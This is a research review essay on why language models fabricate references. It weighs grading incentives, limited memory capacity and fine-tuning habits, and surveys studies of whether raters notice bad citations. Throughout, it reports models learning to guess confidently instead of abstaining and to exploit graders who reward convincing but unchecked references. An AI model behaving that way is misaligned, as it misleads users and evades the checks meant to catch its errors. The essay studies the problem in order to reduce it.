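Training that uses exam questions as a reward might teach a model to guess. For example, the model might answer one question four times, with one correct guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so under Olmo 3's averaging rule the correct guess gets +0.75 and the other three answers get −0.25 each. The three guesses total +0.25, compared with −0.25 for "I don't know". Over many questions, the model becomes more likely to answer and less likely to abstain.

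This only works if some guesses succeed. With a 20% chance of success, four guesses include at least one right answer 59% of the time. With a chance of one in a thousand, that falls to 0.4%, so nearly always every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The chance of guessing a reference the model has never seen is that low or worse, since the model would have to produce the authors, title and year of a real paper. Exam-style scoring therefore gives a model good reason to complete a half-remembered reference but very little reason to invent one, provided the grader checks the answers, because a grader who doesn't check rewards both.

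Longer lists increase the incentive to guess. If a user asks for five papers and the model can correctly cite three, a grader who counts only real papers will never lower its score for adding two guesses.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* offers some evidence that the habit of guessing carries over to other tasks. It cites a result by Yin in which a model trained with rewards on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, later hallucinated in tasks involving software tools, where declining would have been correct. Only responses with the right number earned a reward, so the training never rewarded declining. The result shows carry-over from an exam to another kind of task, but it doesn't establish which feature of the training caused it, and using software tools is a different task from citing papers.

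GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest otherwise. The model declines 63% of questions by default but 1.5% when told to guess, so it can clearly switch between declining and guessing. It could in principle learn to guess in exams and be careful with references.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the scoring argument and extends it to reward models, which it says also penalize abstention and can favour confident, detailed fabrications. The argument then no longer depends on carry-over from tests, since a reward model can directly score an answer that includes a reading list. But this version is the same as the incentive explanation, and it depends on what reward models prefer, which a review of benchmarks can't show.

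A few tests cover citations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, requires citations for factual claims, and uses a judge that searches the web for evidence. But Kalai and colleagues expect specialist hallucination tests like this one to have little influence. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. How well this rule discourages invention depends on the task. Inventing a precedent loses all the credit for a memo that could have passed without one, but if the criteria require a precedent and the model can't find one, leaving it out and making it up may both score zero.

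No experiment has yet linked guessing on benchmarks to fabricated references. Naboulsi notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both inability and incentive but don't separate the two empirically. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for wrong exam answers, then ask each for references on obscure topics. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues suggest a cause of fabricated references unrelated to scoring: a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

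## The view that models cannot hold or tell apart rare references

Models may fabricate references because they lack the capacity to store the true reference or to tell it from similar ones. This can happen even if no grader rewards invention. The case for this view rests on a theorem about text prediction, measurements of how much a network can store, and how easy references are to imitate.

### Writing and judging

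The theorem, from Kalai and colleagues, connects writing true statements with recognising them. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can also be used to classify statements, accepting as true any with a high enough probability. If it misclassifies many statements, it must also make mistakes when it writes.

To prove this, they set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

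writing error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a language model, δ is the gap between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often they occur in real text. Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero, because scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down could reduce both the gap and the training penalty.

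A model that has never seen a certain person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its judging error rate is 1/2. The formula then gives a floor of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, for how often the model writes a wrong date. It actually does so 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

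### Facts that appear only once

The overall floor on fabrication depends on how often a model needs a fact that wasn't in its training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Kalai and Vempala applied this to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using the example of posts about who ate what, when, where and why. If half of such posts report a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it writes. They also described a calibrated model that makes things up at about that rate, which proves that the floor can't be much higher in general.

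Their theorem covered text written without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions, and to training text that sometimes answers "I don't know":

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and the singleton rate is the share of examples whose question gets an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion examples, the two middle terms reduce this minimum by only about one percentage point. According to the *Nature* version, later experiments largely confirmed the link between singletons and hallucination.

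Suppose the training text contains a billion references to 400 million works, with half of the works cited once and the other half four times each. The singleton rate is then 200 million out of a billion, or 20%. In more text of the same kind, about one reference in five would be to a work the model had never seen, and a calibrated model writing such text would fabricate about one reference in five. The model may have memorised the works cited once, so the fabrications need not involve them. Those works only indicate how many others are missing from the training text.

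But Kalai and Vempala doubt that a large share of references appear only once in training text. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. They therefore see no statistical reason for a model to fabricate references, except perhaps to very recent work, and suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. They argue from how publishing works rather than from a count of references in training text.

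The *Nature* version agrees, so it points instead to how networks store titles. A model that can't represent a distinction will make errors however often it is trained on the facts. For example, older "trigram" models predicted each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it can't distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A network without room for millions of references would have a similar problem.

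### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models can store by training them on invented biographies. Each biography contained facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer, totaling about 47.6 bits of information, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. The researchers used the models' predictions to calculate how many bits the models had learned. With enough training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network), and none stored more than 2.3.

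Other experiments gave different figures for capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found only about 0.8.

Suppose a reference takes 200 bits to store, with 120 for the title, 60 for the authors and 20 for the journal and year. One hundred million references would then take 20 billion bits.

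| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 5.6 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 10 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 25 billion |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters couldn't hold these references even if it stored nothing else. But DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model with roughly 600 billion parameters, could hold them in less than 2% of its parameters. A large model has to store much else too, but lack of room alone is a weak explanation for why it fabricates references.

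### Why exposure is the tighter limit

A model also has to see a reference often enough to learn it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, though not necessarily in the same words. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

It fell much further when they diluted the useful biographies with junk. In these experiments, seven-eighths of the training text described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that each appeared less than once on average. At 100 appearances per useful fact, the junk cut capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Applied to the same 100 million references, their results imply:

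| Training text | Appearances of each reference | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No junk | 1,000 | 2 | 10 billion |
| No junk | 100 | 1 | 20 billion |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | 0.77 | 26 billion |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 0.33 | 60 billion |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | 0.05 | 400 billion |

These are rough extrapolations from models with at most about half a billion parameters. Still, reducing appearances from 1,000 to 100 raises the number of parameters needed about fifteenfold when the training data includes junk, compared with only twofold when it doesn't.

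An obscure paper probably appears far fewer than 100 times in the training data. One with ten citations, a few index entries and a line on each author's CV might appear a few dozen times. That is closer to the junk than to the useful biographies, and the models learned almost nothing about the people in the junk. Kalai and Vempala may be right that most papers appear more than once, but a few more appearances may not help much.

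Extra passes through the training text would help but would take more compute. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

An easier fix is to label good sources. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of each useful biography, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org", the capacity loss at 100 appearances shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned on their own to prioritize remembering the marked text. In the example above, that would cut the requirement from 400 billion parameters to 40 billion. Exposure therefore depends partly on how developers prepare the training text.

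### Learning the form without the fact

A model that hasn't learned a particular reference can still learn what references look like. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then stored less about each passage and more about general patterns. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it almost exactly as often as passages they had never seen, so their correct completions must have come from general patterns rather than memory of the passage.

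Authors' names, journal titles and the usual vocabulary of a field recur in thousands of references, so a model has many chances to learn them. The link between one title and its authors recurs only when somebody mentions that paper. A model can therefore learn all the parts well without learning which ones belong together. This fits İlter's audit, in which most fabricated references were mismatched combinations of such parts.

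Fluency makes the problem worse. Kalai and Vempala point out that hallucination was not a major problem for trigram models because they mostly wrote gibberish. A modern model can write a convincing title, but no rule lets it work out whether the book exists. By contrast, a model can safely write "17 < 124398" even if nobody has written it before, because the rules of arithmetic make it true.

### Why not say "I don't know"?

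Limited capacity explains why a model doesn't know a reference, but not why it makes one up. OpenAI's post about the preprint argues that hallucinations in general aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, even though it has very little capacity.

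They also give an example of a model that didn't abstain when it should have. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday takes less than nine bits to store, so the model had plenty of room for it. It may never have learned the date, but that doesn't explain why it answered anyway.

The theorem doesn't explain this either, because it sets a floor on fabrication only for calibrated models. Suppose a model lacks the reference for 20% of requests, and in the text it learned from, 95% of such requests get a reference and 5% get an admission of not knowing. A calibrated model copies those proportions even though it lacks the references, so it fabricates a reference in about 19% of all requests (0.2 × 0.95). If it learned to abstain whenever it lacked the reference, it would fabricate none.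 Its miscalibration, δ, would then be 0.19, which lowers the floor from 19% to zero.

The example also shows why adding more "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't remove the floor. A calibrated model abstains as often as the text does, but not necessarily on the questions it can't answer. To avoid those errors, it would have to abstain when it hasn't learned the answer, and text prediction doesn't reward that.

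Post-training can break this link. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about the finished chatbots that people ask for references.

Defenders of the capacity view can reply that a model may have to give up some valid statements to avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that some collections of languages cannot be generated with finitely many errors but can be with infinitely many, even if the errors become so rare that their rate is zero. But these results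 concern learning in the limit from examples, and they matter less for references than for most writing, because nobody wants a model to generalise to new references. A model that gave only the references it had learned well would lose some obscure papers but nothing else of value.

A better reply is that a model also needs knowledge to abstain at the right time. If it can't tell real references from fabricated ones, it can't withhold only the fabricated ones. Suppose it could offer 600 real references and 400 fabricated ones, and is equally confident in all of them. It can give all 1,000 or none, and giving none would make it useless as a source of references. This defence works only if the model can't tell them apart. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's own probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions, which suggests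 that models often can tell the difference.

Defenders can also argue that the habit of asserting comes from the training text. Authors who have no source for a claim usually cut it or leave it without a reference, and rarely write that they looked for a paper and couldn't find one. The training text therefore contains countless completed references and very few examples of what to write when the writer doesn't have one. This explains why a base model would fabricate references, but a chatbot also learns from example answers, which could show it how to decline.

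## The view that example answers teach models to supply references on request

Suppose the fine-tuning data includes a request for three papers on sleep and memory, and the person writing the example answer looks up three good ones. A model that has never learned those papers can't work out from the request which ones to name, but it can learn to answer a request for papers with a list of papers.

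The compliance explanation is based on this habit of supplying whatever is asked for. It can hold even if no rater falls for a fabrication, the model hasn't run out of room, and all the references in the examples are real.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman made a well-known case for this view in an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley. He cofounded OpenAI and led the team that developed ChatGPT, according to Local News Matters.

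According to The Decoder's summary of the talk, Schulman compared a base model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Training on an example question about the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to output answers from the graph if the graph contains "sci-fi". Training on an example question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches it to output answers that aren't in the graph if the graph doesn't contain "Solo", even though the example answer is correct in both cases.

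People who write example answers can't tell these cases apart, because they can't see which facts the model has already learned. Adding "I don't know" to some examples doesn't solve the problem, because using it for a fact the model has learned teaches the model to withhold such facts. The same problem arises when another model writes the examples, as with most of Olmo 3's. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has learned facts they haven't.

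Gao (2021) had made a more general version of the argument in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. A model that imitates a better-informed person will ask for information only as often as that person does, then guess whatever it is missing and act as confidently as if it knew.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added that training a model on an answer it doesn't know can have two results. The model may memorise that answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise, as developers want models to do, and so learn to make things up.

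Some of Goldberg's readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that training on the Han Solo question makes "Solo" a more likely answer next time, which is just ordinary learning. Another cited OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in which fine-tuned models hallucinated less than base models.

### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the first careful test of whether new facts in the examples cause harm. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 of its answers to each question and classed a fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of examples with different shares of unknown facts.

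The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all and did worse on test questions. A simple equation fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer correctly, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy on such a set fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

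The model also got worse at recalling some facts it had known well. When the researchers trained it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the questions it had originally answered most reliably was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes.

In their main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues mostly found that the model began to fail questions it used to get right. Schulman was concerned with questions the model could never answer, so this result does not prove his argument.

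Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the decline in newer models and looked for its cause. In one model, accuracy on well-known facts peaked at 93% and fell to 78% as it learned new facts. They then taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, the realistic names had lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4. If the damage came from a general habit of answering without knowing, both kinds should have done equal harm.

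Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already in the network. This undermines the 2024 result as evidence for a learned habit of guessing. It doesn't refute the compliance explanation for references, because the test included only questions the model could answer before training, and a model that had learned to answer every question would still place Milan in Italy.

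Interference might also produce some fabricated references, since new papers have authors and titles much like those of old ones. *PRISM* (2026) points to another possible cause, citing work by Ghosal and colleagues in which training on poorly stored facts led models to give generic, plausible answers even when they had stored the right one.

### Blind guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested something closer to Schulman's claim in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They proposed that when a model can't learn the answers to unfamiliar examples, it learns the best blind guess, which is the mix of answers those examples usually have.

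They first tried this with Llama 2 7B, a base model, on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, each half the time. A model that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each gets an average penalty of 0.69 on these questions, compared with 1.39 if it spreads its guesses evenly over all four letters. It can therefore improve its training score without learning any of the answers. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's guesses came to an even split between B and C.

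The researchers then used trivia questions and trained three versions of the model:

- With correct answers to every example, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar examples, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers scattered at random, it declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

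The third version is the important control. Simply adding admissions of ignorance to the examples doesn't teach a model when to use them.

In a similar test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

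When a model can't supply real papers that fit a request, its best guess is a reference with plausible authors, a plausible title and a suitable journal. It can learn to write such references from examples whose references are all accurate, so checking every reference in the example answers would not solve this problem.

### When better examples make a worse model

Trivia answers are a few words long, while reading lists contain many separate claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied longer answers by asking models for short biographies and checking each claim against Wikipedia.

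The researchers first let a Llama 2 7B base model look up documents while writing biographies, which raised the share of correct claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. When they trained the same model on those biographies, it got 35.7% of its claims right without retrieval, slightly less than the 37.9% it got after training on biographies it had written unaided. Accuracy fell much further, to 23.5%, when they used preference training with the retrieval-based biographies labelled as preferred and the model's own as rejected.

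They also trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 general requests with human-written answers. For one variant, they kept the human answers to requests for things like stories but replaced the answers to factual requests with the base model's own.

| Llama 2 70B | Claims correct | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five sample biographies | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
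| Fine-tuned on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuned with its own factual answers | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers, then preference training | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |

Human examples made the model write more, and most of what it added was wrong. Using the model's own factual answers as examples instead avoided more than half of the additional errors. Part of the remaining increase could come from longer biographies, because a model that writes more about an obscure person has more chances to be wrong.

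Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found no such benefit when they tried the *FLAME* method on Qwen3 4B, a newer base model. They suggest that training a model on its own answers can reinforce the errors in them. They instead took 3,468 example answers and removed the claims that the base model couldn't recall. For each factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. They kept a claim if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradiction. About 79% of the factual claims passed. A rewriting model deleted the others, and replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little was left.

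They then asked for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model declined 4 requests, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of its claims. After training on the trimmed examples, it declined 252, and the share of supported claims rose to 56.2%. Judging from the totals, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model had made things up.

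Some of the trimmed examples were refusals, so the improvement may come partly from showing the model how to decline. But when Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in otherwise identical examples, they again found that unknown claims cause hallucination. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's developers have already applied the general lesson by matching Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned earlier.

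### Telling compliance from unchecked grading

The compliance explanation predicts that fabrication rises during supervised fine-tuning, before any rater has compared two answers, while the strong form of the incentive explanation predicts that it rises later. In the *FLAME* experiment, wrong claims roughly doubled during supervised fine-tuning and then rose by almost another third during preference training, which gives both explanations some support. But the experiment measured errors in biographies, and the pattern could be different for references.

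The two explanations also differ on what triggers fabrication. A model that has learned to comply should fabricate references mainly when a user asks for sources. A grader that rewards any visible reference would also encourage models to add references nobody requested. Naboulsi found that asking for citations sharply raises fabrication in post-trained models but not in most base models, and a test with requests for longer answers indicated that length alone doesn't explain the increase. This fits the compliance explanation well, but it also fits a grader who rewards references only when the user asked for them.

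Testing different remedies would show most clearly whether compliance or unchecked grading causes fabrication. If compliance is the cause, changing the example answers should reduce fabrication even with the same graders. If unchecked grading is the cause, fabrication should return during preference training however good the examples were. The biography experiments support changing the examples, but a direct test would need to count fabricated references before and after each training stage.

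### Why later training might leave the habit in place

Even if example answers create the habit, later training stages could remove it. Schulman and Goldberg both expected reinforcement learning to help. Schulman planned to use examples to teach a model how to express uncertainty and rewards to teach it when to do so. Goldberg argued that a model that makes things up will eventually get bad scores and learn to stop.

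Preference training can penalize a fabricated reference only if the grader notices it. Schulman acknowledged that raters may lack the information to verify a statement, and that human approval rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Models may therefore learn to fabricate references from example answers that supply them on request, and keep doing it because graders don't check them.

Kang and colleagues showed how much the reward affects whether models guess. They gave models 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The models guessed at unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, but increasingly declined when it lost none. With no penalty for "I don't know", guessing scores higher on average only if the guess is more than 60% likely to be right.

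Reward models can learn a similar error from their own training examples. Kang and colleagues trained some reward models on data in which every unfamiliar answer was correct. On new questions, those models gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether they were right or wrong. If raters approved most of the references in the training data that were unfamiliar to a reward model, the model could likewise learn to give unfamiliar references high scores.

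Even a grader who checks every reference may struggle to correct a model that never declines. Goldberg noted that reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it. Under Olmo 3's rule, four fabricated answers with equal scores produce no adjustment. Becker and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuned model declined in 4 of 500 cases. At that rate, a group of four answers would include a refusal only about 3% of the time. The example answers therefore affect how much a good grader can achieve later.

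The habit isn't permanent, though. Alibaba's own post-trained version of Qwen3 4B declined 243 of the same 500 biography requests, almost as many as the model trained on trimmed examples. The comparison doesn't show which stage of Alibaba's training taught its version to decline.

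## Do human raters notice bad references?

Thousands of votes collected by two voting sites offer some evidence of whether raters notice bad citations in answers. On one site, members of the public favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as good ones. On the other, researchers favoured answers with good citations and marked down those with bad ones.

### Votes from the public

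Search Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. It opened in March 2025 as a tab of Chatbot Arena, a popular site for comparing chatbots. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses 12,652 votes from the site's first seven weeks. Voters needed no account, could vote at any point in the conversation, and could click a citation to open its source.

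To estimate what voters liked, the researchers added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = s(m_A − m_B + γd)

Here m_A and m_B are the overall strengths of the two chatbots, d is the normalized difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and γ is a coefficient fitted to the votes. If γ is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from the chatbots' strengths alone.

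γ was 0.209 for the number of citations, so between two equally strong chatbots, a one-unit lead in d would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The effect was largest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

Voters might have liked these answers because they were better sourced. To find out, Miroyan and colleagues downloaded more than 20,000 web pages for 780 conversations. A Gemini model split the answers into claims and judged whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Human experts validated some of these judgments.

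| Cited page | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.285 |
| Is irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 |
| Contradicts the claim | Not significant |

Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. A voter who skimmed the cited page could miss some of these mistakes, because the page might be on a related topic or the claim might go only slightly beyond the page's content. Contradictions should be easier to spot, but they didn't measurably hurt an answer either. There may have been too few of them to detect an effect.

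Another possible explanation for the irrelevant citations is that voters were rewarding the extra claims in longer answers and ignoring the citations attached to them. An answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of every kind, and Search Arena's voters liked long answers even more than they liked citations (the coefficient for length was 0.334). Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. A proper test would show voters the same answer with good citations, with bad ones and with none.

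One of their side experiments comes a little closer to that. In the ordinary Chatbot Arena, they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, and turned off citations to avoid biasing the vote. The version with search won 143 votes and lost 156, not a significant difference. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, the version without search lost to other chatbots with search by 126 votes to 90. Visible citations may have contributed to that loss, but the opponents were also different, and Search Arena's users ask more questions that need current information.

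### Votes from researchers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers to vote on SciArena, a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Most were doctoral students, and all had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training before voting. The site had collected 20,832 votes by January 2026.

The number of citations hardly mattered to these voters, with a coefficient of 0.039. For a sample of 3,000 votes, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini judge whether each citation supported the answer. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones −0.154. A one-unit lead in bad citations would therefore cut an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 46%.

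The votes were also fairly consistent. A second expert from a similar field, judging the same pair of answers, agreed with the first 82% of the time, and researchers who judged a pair again after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time. On Search Arena, experts who reviewed 100 votes agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. The gap is partly because only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted.

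Expertise probably explains some of the difference between the two sites, but they differ in other ways too. SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages from the literature and removes formatting such as bold text, while Search Arena's chatbots ran their own searches and could cite blogs, videos and social media. Each team also normalized its own data, so the signs of the coefficients are safer to compare than their exact sizes.

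The negative coefficient on SciArena doesn't prove that researchers opened the papers. An answer that misrepresents a paper is often wrong about the science too, and an expert can reject a false claim without looking at its source. Expertise helps less when a fabricated reference is attached to a true claim, because the claim would look right to the expert and the reference might too.

### New sources and repeated citations

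In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's votes and found that more citations made an answer less likely to win. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3).

The likeliest reason for the change of sign is that Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from the diversity of sources. They measured diversity with Shannon's formula for entropy:

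diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Three simple answers illustrate how the two measures come apart:

| Answer | Citations | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Cites four papers once each | 4 | 2 |
| Cites the same four papers twice each | 8 | 2 |
| Cites eight papers once each | 8 | 3 |

If diversity stays the same, a higher citation count mostly means that an answer cites the same papers again, as the second answer does. Hou and colleagues found that raters disliked this repetition but liked diversity, which raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points per standard deviation. SciArena's own analysis used only the count, so its small positive coefficient may reflect both the raters' liking for new sources and their dislike of repetition.

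Hou and colleagues also controlled for the length of each answer and for how much of its content the other answer lacked, and they allowed preferences to vary between pairs of models and between fields. They dropped ties, which the original analysis had counted as half a win for each side, and kept only pairs in which both answers had at least one citation. Any of these changes could have helped to reverse the sign. Both estimates are small, and neither suggests that a long list of references can persuade researchers to prefer an answer.

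The same team also studied 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a set of research questions on which 31 annotators with doctoral-level training had compared answers from two models. The effects were in the same direction but larger. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points and citation count lowered it by 6.5.

These answers ended with reference lists, which allowed a test of something closer to fabrication. In some answers, a numbered citation had no entry in the list, or the list had an entry that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in such mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points, though with only 169 pairs the confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 17 points. Four automated judges did not reliably apply this penalty to the same answers.

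Hou and colleagues suggest that raters were sensibly penalizing errors such as hallucinated citations. But a rater can spot a mismatch by comparing the text with the reference list, so the result indicates that these raters read the references carefully, not that they looked them up. A fabricated reference with a matching entry in the list wouldn't count as a mismatch.

### Why these votes say little about invented references

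The answers in all three analyses came mostly from systems that look up documents before answering. Citations from these systems usually lead to something real, so the votes are mainly evidence of how raters treat real sources that don't support the claim, rather than fabricated ones. SciArena also tells its models to cite only the papers they are given and uses software to match each citation to that list.

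Search Arena's chatbots had more freedom to produce a bad link, but Miroyan and colleagues excluded conversations from their citation analysis when a cited page wouldn't download for technical or legal reasons. An invented web address would also fail to download, so the analysis probably left out many of the answers that would have revealed most about fabrication.

An invented link can be easier to catch than an unsupported citation, because one click may be enough to show that the page doesn't exist. A reference written from memory often has no link, so it takes longer to check. Voters are unlikely to make that effort, since they reward citations to irrelevant pages that they could check with one click.

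These votes also don't test the comparison that the strong incentive claim depends on, between an answer with a fabricated reference and an otherwise equal answer that admits to having none. Search Arena mostly compares answers with more citations to answers with fewer, and Hou and colleagues excluded answers without any. The coefficient of 0.209 measures the effect of having more citations than the other answer, so it isn't an estimate of the 0.2 bonus that the earlier example assumed for having a visible reference at all, although the two numbers are close.

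### Do voters open the links?

A record of what voters clicked would be the most direct evidence of whether they checked sources. Miroyan and colleagues say their dataset contains model identities, votes, conversations, and technical data such as the web addresses retrieved, but they don't mention clicks. Without click records, nobody can tell voters who never opened a source from voters who opened it and didn't mind what they found.

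Voters probably rarely checked the references thoroughly, because doing so would have taken a lot of work. The researchers downloaded about 26 pages per conversation (20,000 divided by 780). At 30 seconds a page, a voter would need 13 minutes to look at them all, and probably longer to compare each page with the claim it is cited for. Someone who came to the site for an answer has little reason to do that before voting.

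The annotators for SciArena and ResearchQA could consult the cited papers, but we can't tell from their votes how often they did.

### What happens when checking is the job

The 2023 study by Liu and colleagues offers better evidence of what raters can do when they must check references. Its annotators were 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They first rated how helpful and informative an answer was, and only then opened the cited pages and judged whether each one supported the sentence that cited it.

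| System | Usefulness (out of 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The inverse relation between usefulness and citation accuracy is very strong (a correlation of −0.96), but it depends mostly on Bing Chat and YouChat. Of the two systems in the middle, the more useful one also has slightly higher citation accuracy.

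Liu and colleagues doubt that raters disliked accurate citations themselves. Bing Chat tended to copy or closely paraphrase the pages it cited, so its sentences were well supported but sometimes irrelevant, which raters could reasonably find unhelpful. For example, when the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated material about biological evolution.

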